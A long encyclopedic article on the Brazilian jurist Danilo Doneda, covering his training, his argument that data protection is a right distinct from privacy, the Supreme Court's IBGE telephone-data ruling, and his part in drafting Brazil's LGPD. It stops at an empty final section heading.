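# Danilo Doneda, Brazilian jurist of data protection law

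## Doneda's training, posts and public roles

Danilo Cesar Maganhoto Doneda (17 July 1970 – 4 December 2022) was a Brazilian civil lawyer and law professor who worked on personal data protection. He published a book on the subject in 2006, when Brazil had no general data protection law, and later helped draft the bill that became one in 2018. In his last years he advised legislators and international bodies on privacy and artificial intelligence.

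Data protection law governs what information companies and public bodies may collect about people, what they may use it for, and to whom they may pass it. It covers *personal data*, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the *data subject*. In an interview with Patricia Fachin (2018), Doneda gave as examples his name, the fact that he was sitting on a sofa somewhere in the world, and the make of the phone he was talking on. Data protection laws let data circulate, and Doneda told Fachin that none of them is a law of secrecy. They give data subjects the means to find out what happens to their data, to correct errors and to object.

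Brazil's general data protection law, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD), Law 13.709 of 2018, binds both businesses and the state. Its regulator, the ANPD, began as a national authority and became an agency under Law 15.352 of 2026, according to *Senado celebra primeiro Dia Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (Senado Notícias, 2026).

### Training in Brazil, Italy and Germany

Doneda came from the southern state of Paraná and earned his law degree at the Federal University of Paraná. In 1996 he entered the graduate programme in law at the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ), where he completed a master's degree and a doctorate under the civil lawyer Gustavo Tepedino. The fullest account of these years is Tepedino's (2023) editorial, *Danilo Doneda, jurista exemplar, o amigo inesquecível*, a friend's tribute written in the months after Doneda's death. It is precise about institutions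 but rather loose about dates.

Tepedino counts him among the leaders of the "civil-constitutional" school. Civil law governs dealings between private persons, including contracts, property, family, inheritance and compensation for harm. Lawyers long treated the civil code as self-sufficient in these matters and left the constitution to govern relations between citizens and the state. The civil-constitutional school rejects that division. Brazil's 1988 constitution places the dignity of the person among the foundations of the republic, and the school holds that this commitment also applies to private relations. In its view, a judge interpreting a contract or a property rule should therefore prefer the reading that protects the person, and should treat property and contract as means to that end.

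Suppose a shop keeps a file on a customer. A lawyer of the older style would ask whether the shop had broken a contract or caused a loss that a court could price. A civil-constitutional lawyer asks how the file affects the customer's freedom and standing, even if no contract forbids it and no money is lost. This approach relies heavily on *personality rights*, the civil law rights that protect a person's name, image, honour and private life, which Tepedino puts first in his list of Doneda's interests. It makes the law somewhat less predictable, since a principle as broad as dignity gives judges considerable discretion. It also explains how a specialist in private law came to a subject that public lawyers and computer specialists often handled elsewhere.

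The school drew heavily on Italian writing, and in the early 2000s, with Tepedino's encouragement, Doneda moved to Italy for his doctoral research. He stayed six years. Data protection seemed remote in Brazil at the time but was already an active political issue in Europe. His host in Rome was Stefano Rodotà, a leading Italian jurist who then headed the country's data protection authority, the Garante.

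Rodotà had just built a library at the authority, but an elderly librarian, protective of the books, kept the public out throughout Doneda's research. Doneda got in only on Rodotà's express orders. He worked there for months among heaps of books, and the librarian asked him every day whether he could put the finished ones back. Eventually, Tepedino recalls, the librarian asked Doneda whether he realised what a responsibility he had as the library's only user. During the stay, in 2002, Doneda and Tepedino interviewed Rodotà for the *Revista Trimestral de Direito Civil*, finishing a few minutes before that year's World Cup final.

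Profiles that Doneda used during his lifetime list two more research stays, at the University of Camerino in central Italy and the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law in Hamburg. Both stays appear in *Danilo Doneda*, a short profile for a Canadian lecture site, and in the International Association of Privacy Professionals' announcement of his election to its board (IAPP, 2021). Neither source gives years.

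According to IDP, the Brasília law school where Doneda taught, Supreme Federal Court justice Edson Fachin later described Doneda's work on personal data as bringing together Italian doctrine and the primacy of the constitution in private law. That description fits Doneda's training. His doctoral thesis became his 2006 book, *Da privacidade à proteção de dados pessoais* ("From privacy to the protection of personal data").

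### From research centre to ministry

Where Doneda worked in 2010 matters more than most details of his career, because the Ministry of Justice published the first draft of a general data protection law that year. Several tributes say he was at the ministry by then. CEDIS's *Nota de Pesar* (2022), the death notice from the research centre he directed, says he worked on the bill at the ministry's consumer protection office "ainda em 2010" (as early as 2010).

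The better evidence suggests that Doneda joined the ministry's consumer protection department, the DPDC, only in 2012, after Laura Schertel Mendes left it for a doctorate in Germany. This account comes from Zanatta's *A proteção coletiva dos dados pessoais no Brasil* (2023), a history of the subject that began as a doctoral thesis and reconstructs the events of 2010 one by one. In August 2010 the DPDC held an international seminar on data protection, and Doneda was its technical organiser as a consultant to UNESCO. When the ministry opened its online consultation on 30 November, he attended the launch as coordinator of a Brazilian observatory of digital policy. The Center for Technology and Society (CTS) at the Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV) law school in Rio had founded the observatory with the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which brings government, business, academics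 and civil society together to oversee the internet in Brazil.

Zanatta knew both Doneda and Mendes, who sat on the panel that examined his thesis at its halfway stage. The title slide of a talk in São Paulo, *A proteção de dados na Sociedade da Informação* (Doneda, 2010), also supports Zanatta's account, since it lists Doneda's affiliation as CTS/FGV-Rio. Any contribution Doneda made to the 2010 draft was therefore as an outside expert.

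At the ministry he became general coordinator for market studies and monitoring in the National Consumer Secretariat (Senacon), which includes the DPDC. It is unclear exactly when he left that post. The undated Canadian profile lists it as a past job and describes him as an adviser to Senacon. By April 2018 the advisory work had also ended. Fachin's introduction to her interview lists both roles in the past tense and adds that he had advised Senacon as a consultant to the United Nations Development Programme.

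### Teaching and advisory work

Doneda taught law in Rio before and during his time at the ministry. According to the Canadian profile, he had earlier taught at UERJ, the Pontifical Catholic University (PUC-Rio) and FGV. By 2018 he was based at IDP, and according to a profile for a privacy conference that year, also titled *Danilo Doneda*, he had returned to UERJ as a visiting professor. At IDP he helped found the Center for Law, Internet and Society (CEDIS), and he was its director by February 2021, when the IAPP announced his board seat. He also taught on the intensive course at the Internet Steering Committee's School of Internet Governance from its first edition, and on some of the school's courses for judges.

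In OAB-SP's *Nota pública de pesar* (2022), dated the day after Doneda's death, the São Paulo bar's privacy committee wrote that he taught at the Federal University of Paraná. None of the profiles from his lifetime lists a post there, and the most likely explanation is that the committee confused where he studied with where he taught.

He took on more advisory roles in the second half of the 2010s. The Canadian profile lists roles with the Internet Steering Committee, a children's project at the Instituto Alana, and the privacy advisory group of UN Global Pulse, the UN Secretary-General's initiative on using big data and artificial intelligence for development, humanitarian action and peace. The 2018 profile repeats these and adds the European Commission, the public health foundation Fiocruz, Open Knowledge Brasil and the editorial board of a civil law journal. It also lists him as an expert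 to the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, which links specialists and regulators across Latin America, Spain and Portugal.

That last role suited him. His colleague Luis Alberto Montezuma, interviewed for Bryant's IAPP article *Privacy community mourns death of Danilo Doneda, Brazilian data protection ‘trailblazer’*, called him "a channel" between Brazil and the Spanish-speaking countries. This is a friend's praise after a death, but Tepedino mentions some of the work behind it. Doneda took part, by Tepedino's account, in the debate that began in 2022 on reforming Argentina's data protection law, and in drafting data protection rules for Ameripol, the association of police forces of the Americas.

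In February 2021 Doneda joined the board of the IAPP, which then had more than 65,000 members in 151 countries. Two others joined with him: Julie Brill, Microsoft's chief privacy officer and a former US federal trade commissioner, and Faith Myers of the health care company McKesson. By then, Brazil's Chamber of Deputies had nominated him to the National Data Protection Council (CNPD), the ANPD's advisory body, though the IAPP's announcement mistakenly attributed the nomination to the "U.S. House of Representatives". In 2022 he joined a commission of jurists that prepared a text on artificial intelligence for Brazil's Senate.

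The tributes contain other factual errors. Bryant dates the approval of the Marco Civil, Brazil's law on the rights and duties of internet users and providers, to 2015, but it is Law 12.965 of 2014, and CEDIS gives the correct year. The São Paulo bar committee says Doneda sat on a council that guided the creation of the ANPD. This seems to be a mistaken reference to the CNPD, which advises the ANPD and could hardly have existed before it.

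### The UNESCO guidelines for judges

One of his last works was a 23-page handbook for courts, UNESCO's *Guidelines for Judicial Actors on Privacy and Data Protection* (2022). Tepedino identifies Doneda as its author. The handbook is meant for judges who have to weigh privacy or data protection against another right, most often freedom of expression. It starts with the foundations and limits of privacy rights, then covers the balancing of rights and the growth of data protection regulation, with case law from national, regional and international bodies throughout.

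The section on balancing is the longest, at about nine pages, and is based on the principle of proportionality. A court applying this principle to a measure that restricts a right asks, in order, whether the measure is suitable, meaning that it serves its stated aim; whether it is necessary, meaning that nothing milder would work as well; and, if it passes both tests, whether the gain is worth the harm to the right. For instance, a newspaper that wants to print a politician's medical record might pass the first test by showing that the record informs voters, but fail the second because a summary would inform them equally well.

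Doneda's legal training had made this subject familiar to him, since under the method judges settle disputes by reference to fundamental rights. The European Commission's training catalogue for justice professionals lists the UNESCO handbook in seven languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian, for judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court staff.

### Death and honours

Doneda died on 4 December 2022, aged 52. He was still a member of the IAPP board, the CNPD and the Senate's commission on artificial intelligence, which delivered its final text that month.

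The ANPD named a prize after him in 2023, a competition for academic papers on data protection. The second edition drew entries from every region of Brazil, and ANPD (2025) published the winning papers. The jury gave second place to a paper on a person's right to an explanation of automated decisions.

The memorial volume *Direitos Fundamentais e Novas Tecnologias* (Cueva, Tauk and colleagues, 2024) contains 952 pages of essays by judges, professors and practising lawyers, with Tepedino and Mendes among the editors. Two of its seven parts concern artificial intelligence, and others deal with the state's use of personal data, online speech and children. IDP and the Internet Steering Committee have founded a Danilo Doneda International Chair, which is to bring a foreign professor to Brazil each year and support a law course at the School of Internet Governance.

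The most public of the honours is National Data Protection Day, which the senators Eduardo Gomes and Rodrigo Cunha proposed in a bill in July 2022. Gomes later explained, in the transcript of Senado Federal's *108ª Sessão Especial* (2026), that they had meant it to fall on 14 August, the anniversary of the LGPD. After Doneda died while the bill was before the Senate, Gomes (2022), in *Emenda nº -PLEN (PL 2076 de 2022)*, proposed moving the day to 17 July, Doneda's birthday.

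According to the Senate's log of the bill, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2076, de 2022* (2022), senators received the amendment on 7 December, three days after Doneda's death, and approved the amended bill on 15 December. The Chamber of Deputies took nearly three years more. The bill became Law 15.254 on 6 November 2025, which made 17 July 2026 the first National Data Protection Day. The Senate marked it with a special session on 10 August.

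## Why data protection is more than privacy

In his 2004 doctoral thesis and the 2006 book based on it, Doneda argued that data protection grew out of the right to privacy and then became a right of its own. *Resenha do livro “Da privacidade à proteção de dados pessoais”* (Valim, 2022), a review of the 2019 edition, lists Edson Fachin among the thesis examiners. Fachin was on the Supreme Court when it took up the same question in 2020.

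### From seclusion to control

In 1890 two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, published an article defending a "right to be let alone". Earlier law had protected aspects of private life separately, and Doneda credited the article with joining them into one idea. By Valim's account, Doneda traced the wish for seclusion to the nation state, which left people a sphere free of government, and to industrial cities, where smaller homes gave families the means to shut others out. A right designed for those conditions is fulfilled as long as nobody intrudes on a person's private life.

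Databases can affect people without intruding on their private lives. In *A proteção dos dados pessoais como um direito fundamental*, Doneda (2011) took up Rodotà's 1973 point that the real novelty of computers was to turn scattered information into organised information. Somebody already knows each of a person's purchases, payments and addresses, and each may be trivial. But a firm that holds them all can judge the person by them, often without the person knowing that the file exists. In his 2018 interview with Patricia Fachin, Doneda gave the example of an online shop that knows a customer well enough to pick the right moment to charge more. The customer pays more even though the shop has exposed no secret.

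The customer lacks a say in how others use the data. Doneda (2010), in *A proteção de dados pessoais nas relações de consumo*, a book for the Ministry of Justice's consumer protection school, called control the clearest difference between data protection and privacy proper. Privacy protects a "negative" freedom, the freedom not to expose oneself. Data protection gives people an effective choice about what happens to their information, including the choice to share it. Doneda summarised this on a slide for his São Paulo talk that year as "Do segredo ao controle" (from secrecy to control). Germany's Constitutional Court had already named the idea in its census ruling of 15 December 1983, which recognised a right to *informational self-determination*, a person's power to control how others obtain, hold, process and pass on data about them.

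Nobody can supervise a database from outside, so this power needs rules that bind whoever holds the data. In 2011 Doneda traced the rules to the United States, where officials in the 1960s planned a National Data Center to merge census, employment, tax and social security records. Public opposition ended the plan, but smaller databases kept multiplying, and in 1973 a government committee drew up standards for all of them. From these and later European texts Doneda distilled five principles:

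- The existence of a database must be public knowledge.
- The data must be accurate.
- Any use must fit the purpose announced before collection.
- People must be able to see their data and have errors corrected.
- The holder must keep the data secure.

Doneda stressed the practical value of the purpose principle, which limits transfers to third parties and gives courts a test of whether a use of data is reasonable. For example, a pharmacy that collects an address to deliver medicine cannot sell that address to an insurer, even if it is publicly listed.

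Doneda's last step was a constitutional argument, and it met serious opposition. Brazil's 1988 constitution did not mention a right to data protection, so he derived one from its guarantees of equality, freedom, dignity and private life, read in light of the risks of automated processing. But article 5 protects private life in item X and deals with data only in item XII, which covers the secrecy of correspondence and of telegraphic, data and telephone communications. The jurist Tércio Sampaio Ferraz Júnior had argued in 1993 that item XII protects the act of communicating, not the data themselves. On his reading, a trader who compiles a file of unfavourable assessments of people and sends it privately to a business partner breaches no secrecy, but an outsider who intercepts the file does. Ferraz also worried that if data were inviolable, someone who lawfully came across evidence of a crime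 could not report it. The Supreme Court endorsed his view in a decision written by Justice Sepúlveda Pertence.

Doneda replied that this reading treats every problem as an intercepted communication. It leaves people unprotected when someone harms them by misusing a file, as could happen with the trader's file. He asked judges to read items X and XII together. Ferraz's worry about reporting crimes does not defeat that proposal, because data protection does not make data inviolable. It requires a proper justification for each use, and reporting a crime normally has one.

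### Why not property or habeas data

In 2010, Doneda rejected the idea of giving people control over their data by making it their property. Several American writers, among them the law professor Lawrence Lessig, had proposed this on the theory that a market in data would balance costs and benefits. Doneda objected that people have many interests in their data besides money, and that property law would account only for its price.

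Doneda preferred to start from personality rights. The law protects a person's image even when a photograph circulates far from the person it shows, and he thought the same of data. He wrote "Os dados pessoais são a pessoa" (personal data are the person). This overstates the case, since a detail such as a postcode is not literally the person, but the idea has a clear practical consequence. People who hand over data can still ask to see it, correct it or object to its use, unlike someone who sells a car and has no further say over it.

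Brazil was the first country to adopt *habeas data*, a constitutional action that lets people see and correct records about themselves. Doneda (2007), in *O habeas data no ordenamento brasileiro e a proteção de dados pessoais*, attributed the action's limits to its origin. Brazil had just emerged from military rule, and citizens wanted to see the files that the security agencies had kept on them. An early draft of the 1988 constitution also included a right to see and correct records in public or private hands, and it restricted the processing of data on beliefs, party or union membership and private life. The final text kept only the court action.

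Doneda found habeas data far too weak for modern data processing. A person must first ask the holder for the data and be refused or ignored, and then hire a lawyer, which habeas corpus does not require. A successful claim brings only access and correction, so it does little for someone whose data are accurate but held by someone who should not have them. The constitution also limits the action to databases of government bodies or "of a public character", although consumer law later extended that phrase to cover private consumer files. Above all, people have to suspect that something is wrong before they can sue, and most processing happens out of their sight.

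The courts had made matters worse. In the early years, some turned away relatives of people the regime had killed, holding that the right died with its holder. Most cases filed before the action was regulated by law in 1997 never reached a decision on the merits.

Doneda wanted Brazil to keep habeas data, either by widening the action to serve every purpose of data protection or by using it as one tool for access and correction within a larger system. Argentina had borrowed this Brazilian invention and developed it so far that the European Union judged Argentina's data protection adequate, a first for a Latin American country. Brazil has in effect chosen the larger system, since the LGPD created new rights and left habeas data in place.

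### The limits of consent

Doneda distrusted consent as a way to protect people's right to control their data. Valim reports that in his book he used the phrase "myth of consent" for the belief that a person's agreement can legitimise any use of data. People who refuse often have to do without the service, and the company asking has far more power than they do.

Doneda was blunter with Fachin. He said the average Brazilian used about six online services and would need many hours just to read their privacy policies, let alone understand or agree with them. He regarded the policies as legal defences that companies prepared in advance and wrote so that nobody would read them.

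The history of data protection laws supports the same conclusion. Doneda followed the scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger in sorting these laws into generations. Laws of the late 1970s let citizens refuse to give their data, but the state and business had come to depend on data so heavily that refusing shut people out of ordinary life. Laws of the 1980s gave people more information and a part in later stages of processing, but only a minority could manage the effort of using these rights. Later laws therefore raised the standard for everyone and no longer left some uses of sensitive data, such as health records, to individual choice alone.

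Doneda still gave consent a role, but as an authorisation tied to a stated purpose rather than a contract. People can therefore withdraw it at any time, though anyone who withdraws it abusively may owe compensation.

The theory begins with individual control but ends with rules that apply whatever the individual chooses, so a critic could fairly say that "control" is the wrong word. Consumer law offers a partial answer, because it also combines choice with minimum standards. Shoppers choose their own kettle, but no shop may sell them one with faulty wiring. The drawback is that someone other than the data subject has to decide which uses of data are acceptable.

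### Public records

Data protection can also shield powerful people from scrutiny. To check on a government, citizens need to know who is on its payroll and who wins its contracts, but this information includes names, which are personal data. Doneda accepted in 2011 that courts would sometimes have to weigh privacy against free expression and the right to information, but he did not work out how they should do it.

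Doneda thought Brazilian lawyers were too quick to classify information as public or private, secret or open, and then apply a fixed rule to each category. In 2007 he asked them to consider instead the context in which somebody collected the information, the purpose, and how it was used. Under this approach, a company cannot harvest a record just because anyone can see it, and an official cannot withhold one just because it contains a name.

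The Supreme Court's rulings on public salaries fit this approach. In 2015 the court allowed public bodies to publish the names and pay of civil servants online. In a 2011 case, it had excluded home addresses and identity numbers from publication. Taxpayers can see where their money goes from names and salaries without also knowing home addresses.

Bruno Bioni, a co-founder of the research association Data Privacy Brasil, reportedly complained in 2026 that public bodies use the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, to close public data. In a well-known earlier case, Inep, the federal institute for education statistics, cited the LGPD in February 2022 when it took down detailed exam and school census files and issued reduced versions. Inep had some reason for concern, since a detailed record can identify a pupil even without a name. But that risk is a much weaker reason to withdraw files researchers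 rely on than to remove or group the risky fields. Such refusals misapply Doneda's idea, but the idea also makes them easier to justify, because citing a fundamental right sounds more respectable than citing secrecy.

### The telephone list in the Supreme Court

A list of names, addresses and telephone numbers seems to need protection least, since printed directories contained all of this information for decades. Doneda himself told Fachin that some personal information, such as a name, is public and needs no protection.

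Doneda had been more careful in 2010. He quoted the British lawyer Paul Sieghart, who observed that his own name was harmless in the London telephone directory but could hurt him in a list of potential subversives or bad credit risks. The danger depends on what someone combines the data with and how they use the result. Doneda also cited a 1999 decision of the Superior Court of Justice that a telephone company may not give out the details of a customer who has asked to stay out of the directory. His later remark is consistent with his 2010 position only if it refers to the name alone, not to a whole customer file that passes to a new holder.

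Sieghart's example also exposes a flaw in Doneda's 2011 definition of personal data, which in principle excluded other people's opinions about a person. "Bad credit risk" is arguably such an opinion, so a strict reading would leave out the entry that does the damage. The EU's Court of Justice took a broader view in 2017, when it held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data.

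In April 2020 the Brazilian government issued Provisional Measure 954, which ordered telephone companies to give the state statistics office, IBGE, the names, numbers and addresses of their customers, about 226 million in all. A provisional measure has the force of law at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. The pandemic had stopped face-to-face interviews, and the government feared a "statistic blackout", as Data Privacy Brasil (2020) acknowledged in its oral argument against the measure. IBGE wanted the data for its continuous household survey, which measures unemployment, according to Congresso em Foco.

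The national bar council and four political parties challenged the measure. Justice Rosa Weber suspended it on 24 April, and on 7 May the full court upheld her order by ten votes to one, with Justice Marco Aurélio dissenting. As an advocate for the Brazilian Socialist Party, Doneda asked the court to strike down the provisions that ordered the transfer (Doneda, 2020, *Registro da sustentação oral no julgamento da ADI 6389*). In its written brief, Data Privacy Brasil warned the justices against the "conceptual trap" of secrecy. Bioni, Zanatta and Rielli later published a journal version of that brief, which defends data protection as a fundamental right separate from privacy.

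Weber's reasoning applied whether or not the telephone numbers were secret. She found that the measure did not properly define how and for what purpose IBGE would use the data, and that it lacked safeguards against leaks and misuse. The LGPD was not yet in force, which left customers more exposed. The measure also required far more data than its purpose seemed to need, since the household survey uses a sample and the companies had to hand over data on every customer. Doneda's slides had covered purpose, necessity and security ten years earlier.

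That overlap does not prove that the court took the principles from him, because European law and the LGPD also contain them. The ruling was also only interim, and the measure lapsed that August before the court could give a final judgment. The ruling still carried weight in 2022, when Data Privacy Brasil's *Sustentação Oral ADI 6649* (2022) cited it as a paradigm case in proceedings on data sharing between federal bodies. Doneda also argued in those proceedings, three months before his death. In *Sustentação oral na ADI n. 6649*, Doneda (2022) told the justices that the state may use data to modernise, but that citizens must not bear the burden and must be able to keep trusting the state.

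### A separate right in the constitution

Constitutional Amendment 115, of 10 February 2022, gave data protection its own item in article 5. The item guarantees the right "under the terms of the law", including in digital media, leaving the details to legislation such as the LGPD. Senator Eduardo Gomes, who was also behind National Data Protection Day, sponsored the amendment. He has reportedly credited Doneda as an inspiration, though a tribute is weak evidence of what led to the amendment. Gomes proposed it in 2019, before the IBGE ruling, so the ruling cannot have prompted the proposal.

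Brazil's right to data protection has American and Brazilian sources as well as European ones, though one objection is that Brazil imported it from Europe. Doneda clearly drew on Rodotà and the German court, and *O Direito Fundamental à Proteção de Dados Pessoais na Constituição Federal Brasileira* recounts that the German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970. But the core principles owe much to the American committee of 1973, and Doneda found the words "habeas data" in two American publications of 1970, well before the Brazilian constitution. Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo had state laws on access to personal data in the 1980s. These laws included elements, such as the purpose principle or informed consent, that federal law still lacked in 2007. The record of habeas data also shows that a local origin does not guarantee success.

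Doneda's own writings support the objection that privacy already covered all this, which makes it harder to answer. He adopted Rodotà's definition of privacy as control over one's information, and in 2011 he called privacy and personal information almost indistinguishable in many situations. If privacy already means control, a second right may be only a new label. The IBGE case also supports the objection, since one of the successful challenges relied on items X and XII before any amendment was in force.

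Doneda gave his best reply in 2007, when he warned that deriving data protection from privacy alone could narrow it. He pointed out that the stricter rules for sensitive data ultimately rest on equality. An employer can use a list of believers to reject a woman who practises her religion openly, even though her religion is no secret. A judge who read privacy broadly might still protect her, but Brazilian judges had not always read it that way, as the Pertence decision showed. Since 2022, her claim has no longer depended on how broadly a court interprets privacy.

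## Drafting a general law and creating an authority

A constitutional right to data protection needs ordinary legislation to set out what shops, hospitals and ministries must do, and a body to check that they do it. Brazil wrote that legislation, the LGPD, before it added the right to its constitution. The work began with trade talks in 2005 and led to the LGPD in 2018, and Doneda took part from the first year.

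### From a trade bloc to a consumer department

The first push came from Argentina, which already had a general data protection law and wanted common rules for Mercosur, the trade bloc it had founded with Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay. Brazil's trade ministry took up the idea for commercial reasons. At a seminar in São Paulo in November 2005, Zanatta recounts, the ministry's e-commerce manager explained that data protection affected Brazil's ability to attract computing work involving personal data. Rodotà, Doneda's host in Rome, advised Brazil at the same seminar to follow Argentina's example.

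Leonardo Bessa, a public prosecutor who had watched Doneda defend his thesis, had recommended him as a legal consultant. From then on Doneda's name circulated in the Ministry of Justice, which had organised the seminar with the trade ministry.

Mercosur never adopted common rules. Its working group finished a text in May 2010, but the bloc's executive body never decided on it. By then the subject had moved to the DPDC, the Ministry of Justice's consumer protection department. Under its director, Ricardo Morishita, the DPDC had begun to propose national policy as well as coordinate the handling of complaints. It had also compared consumer law in four South American countries and found that Argentina had a separate data protection law with a supervisory body, while Brazil relied mainly on its consumer code.

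The subject also suited consumer lawyers, who were used to contracts in which one side knows far more than the other. Their influence shows in the draft bill, which let people defend their data rights in court individually or collectively, as consumer law already did. Collective action matters when a company harms many people, but each too slightly to hire a lawyer. Businesses did not oppose the clause, and it remains in article 22 of the LGPD.

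Doneda told Zanatta that work on a first draft began in 2008 in Cartagena, Colombia, at a meeting of the Ibero-American Data Protection Network. There he met Laura Schertel Mendes, who was representing the DPDC. Two years later she and Morishita commissioned his study of data protection in consumer relations.

### The Phorm case

The department's best-known data case began while the draft was still being prepared. Phorm, an American advertising company, had a system that worked inside an internet provider's network. It read the addresses of the pages a customer visited, inferred interests such as sport, politics or dating, and used them to choose advertisements. British Telecom dropped the system after protests in the United Kingdom. In March 2010 the press reported that Phorm planned to enter Brazil with the telecoms company Oi and several web portals.

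Oi presented the tool to its broadband customers as a convenience called "Navegador" and switched it on by default. The journalist Elio Gaspari objected that nobody should have to turn off something they never asked for, and that Oi should have said plainly that the tool tracked customers. The DPDC opened a case against Oi on 23 June 2010. On 23 July 2014 it fined the company R$3.5 million for monitoring customers' browsing and selling the data to advertisers. It found that Oi had violated their rights to information and privacy and their protection against misleading advertising. Oi said it had stopped using Phorm in March 2013.

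Zanatta does not mention Doneda having any role in the case. Mendes spoke for the department at a Senate hearing on the case in October 2010. Doneda had joined the DPDC by the time of the fine, but that alone does not show that he was involved in the decision.

Consumer law was enough to punish Oi, but doing so took four years, and the law applied because the people Oi tracked were its customers. It would have been of little use against a ministry that tracked citizens. Other regulators had even narrower concerns. The competition authority, for example, approved a contract between Phorm and another telecoms company, Telefônica, because it considered only the effect on competition.

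### The case for one law

By the end of 2014 Brazil had data rules in its consumer code, its credit history law, its access to information law, the Marco Civil and the regulations of Anatel, the telecoms regulator. At a hearing that December, the software industry's representative, Manoel Antônio dos Santos, asked whether the country needed another law and suggested adding a few articles to an existing one instead. The hearing's record, Senado Federal's *Ata da 50ª Reunião Extraordinária da Comissão de Constituição, Justiça e Cidadania* (2014), lists Doneda as a coordinator at Senacon, speaking for the Minister of Justice. He told the senators that he fully shared Santos's worry about piling law on law, but concluded that scattered rules would conflict and that only a general law could unify them.

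He argued that a general law would give people the same minimum rights everywhere, even in a hospital, which nobody enters by choice, and that they would know where to complain. Companies that followed the rules could exchange data with more confidence, and Brazil could compete for data processing work from abroad, which he said was going to Argentina, Chile and Colombia because they offered foreign companies more security. He counted 102 countries with general laws, 92 of which had a public authority to apply them, though these counts don't measure whether the laws worked.

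His better argument was about power. The telephone companies' representative had assured the senators that his industry protected its customers' data. Doneda replied that a company that says it does not abuse data is only saying that it has power and does not use it. Whoever holds the data has an advantage over the person it describes, even without abusing it, so the duty to be open about data has to apply before any abuse occurs.

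The banks' federation, Febraban, asked the senators to rewrite or reject the bill before them, which came from a senator rather than the ministry. One of its stronger objections was that the bill seemed to allow data processing only to carry out or prepare a contract. It warned that this would disable the systems that detect fraud by comparing each card payment with a customer's usual spending.

### Two consultations and a bill

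The ministry had put its own draft online in late 2010, on a blog modelled on the consultation for the Marco Civil, and received 794 contributions. The draft was deliberately conventional. Doneda held that its core matched the American principles of 1973 and their later international versions, and the resemblance helped the ministry argue that Brazil was following a worldwide trend.

Work then slowed while Congress passed narrower laws, and in October 2014 Senacon said the text had to be revised to take account of them. The second consultation opened on 28 January 2015. Luciano (2016), in *O Poder Executivo está online*, analysed 933 comments on the ministry's platform and reported the consumer secretary's figure of 1,127 contributions by all routes. Monteiro and Bioni, in *Principais inovações da nova versão do Anteprojeto de Lei*, put the number above 1,500. Although anyone could take part,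 Luciano found little variety among the participants, who argued mostly on technical grounds, seldom replied to one another and commented mainly on the opening parts of the text.

The specialists changed the text, and Doneda presented the new version at a seminar in October 2015. Luciano described him then as a consultant to Senacon, so he had probably left the coordinator's post in the ten months since the Senate hearing.

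Consent had been the rule in the January draft, with other reasons for processing data treated as exceptions, but the October version made it one of nine legal grounds. Another was *legitimate interest*, which lets an organisation use data for a lawful purpose of its own without asking each person. A bank checking card payments for fraud is a typical case, so the new ground met much of Febraban's objection. According to Monteiro and Bioni, the use had to fit what people could legitimately expect, the organisation had to be open about it, and people had to have an effective way to object. The change was also consistent with Doneda's own doubts about consent, though it left more to businesses' judgement than a plain consent rule would have.

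President Dilma Rousseff's government sent the text to Congress in May 2016, in its last days, as Bill 5276.

### The design in April 2018

Congress was still considering Bill 5276 and two rival bills when Doneda (2018) explained the proposals to the Internet Steering Committee in *Proteção de dados pessoais*. His slides start with definitions, which determine how far a law reaches. Bill 5276 defined personal data to include identification numbers, location data and electronic identifiers if they related to a person. Anonymised data fell outside the law unless someone could reverse the process with reasonable effort, or a company used the data to build a behavioural profile of a particular person, even one it could not name. The profiling exception would cover a firm that knows a phone's movements and its owner's habits but not the owner's name.

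The bill also distinguished the party that decides how to use data from the *operator* that processes them on its behalf. If a shop hires a computing firm as an operator to store its customer files, the shop still decides how they are used.

Nine principles followed. They built on the five that Doneda had set out in 2011 and added the duties to collect no more than necessary, to prevent harm and not to discriminate. An organisation also needed at least one legal ground for each use:

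- The person consents.
- The organisation has a legal obligation to process the data.
- A public body needs the data for its rights or duties.
- The data serve historical, scientific or statistical research.
- The use protects someone's life or health.
- A contract requires it.
- The organisation needs the data to exercise its rights in legal or administrative proceedings.
- The organisation has a legitimate interest that does not reduce the person's rights.

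These grounds let a general law cover very different situations. A tax office and an online shop must follow the same principles, but the tax office does not need a taxpayer's consent. In return, the bill required public bodies to be more open about what they did and to always have a data protection officer.

The Chamber of Deputies approved a text in May 2018 and the Senate in July, and President Michel Temer signed it on 14 August. The LGPD formally grew out of Bill 4060 of 2012, but most of its structure came from the ministry's rival Bill 5276, which the Chamber had attached to the earlier bill. Among other changes, Congress added a tenth legal ground for processing personal data, the protection of credit, which is valuable to banks and credit bureaus.

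### Who wrote the bill

Tepedino, in *Danilo Doneda, jurista exemplar, o amigo inesquecível*, calls Doneda the main author of the bill that laid the basis for the LGPD, and says he did this work while coordinator at Senacon. OAB-SP says only that he coordinated the draft.

The strongest testimony came eight years before both tributes, at the 2014 Senate hearing, where the lawyer Renato Opice Blum said that Doneda had inspired the ministry's draft and even written it, drawing on his doctoral experience in Europe. People who knew the project well were present, including Paulo Rená da Silva Santarém, who had helped run the first consultation. Doneda spoke later that morning and neither accepted nor corrected the credit.

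Institutional records spread the credit more widely. Governo Eletrônico's *Governo e Sociedade discutem Anteprojeto de Lei sobre Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2011) attributes the first draft to the ministry and FGV's Center for Technology and Society in Rio, where Doneda then worked. In his 2018 slides, Doneda says that the ministry drew up the 2010 text and that the centre and the Internet Steering Committee supported the public debate. He credits the analysis of the 2015 comments to Senacon, the Federal University of Minas Gerais and a web research centre. He does not mention himself, but people who have worked on a government bill usually present it as the government's, so the omission reveals little about his role.

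Tepedino's claim about Doneda's work as coordinator can only apply to the second draft, which became Bill 5276, because Doneda did not join the ministry until 2012.

The department had certainly adopted his ideas. In June 2017 its acting director signed a note to Congress, Senacon's *Contribuições acerca dos pontos a serem abordados na Lei de Tratamento* (2017), which explains the purpose principle almost word for word as Doneda's 2011 article does, without naming him. This is good evidence of his influence, but it does not establish who drafted which clause. On balance, Doneda can fairly be called the leading drafter of the ministry's bill, though calling him the author of the LGPD would leave out his colleagues, the people whose comments changed the text, and Congress.

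### An authority, vetoed and rebuilt

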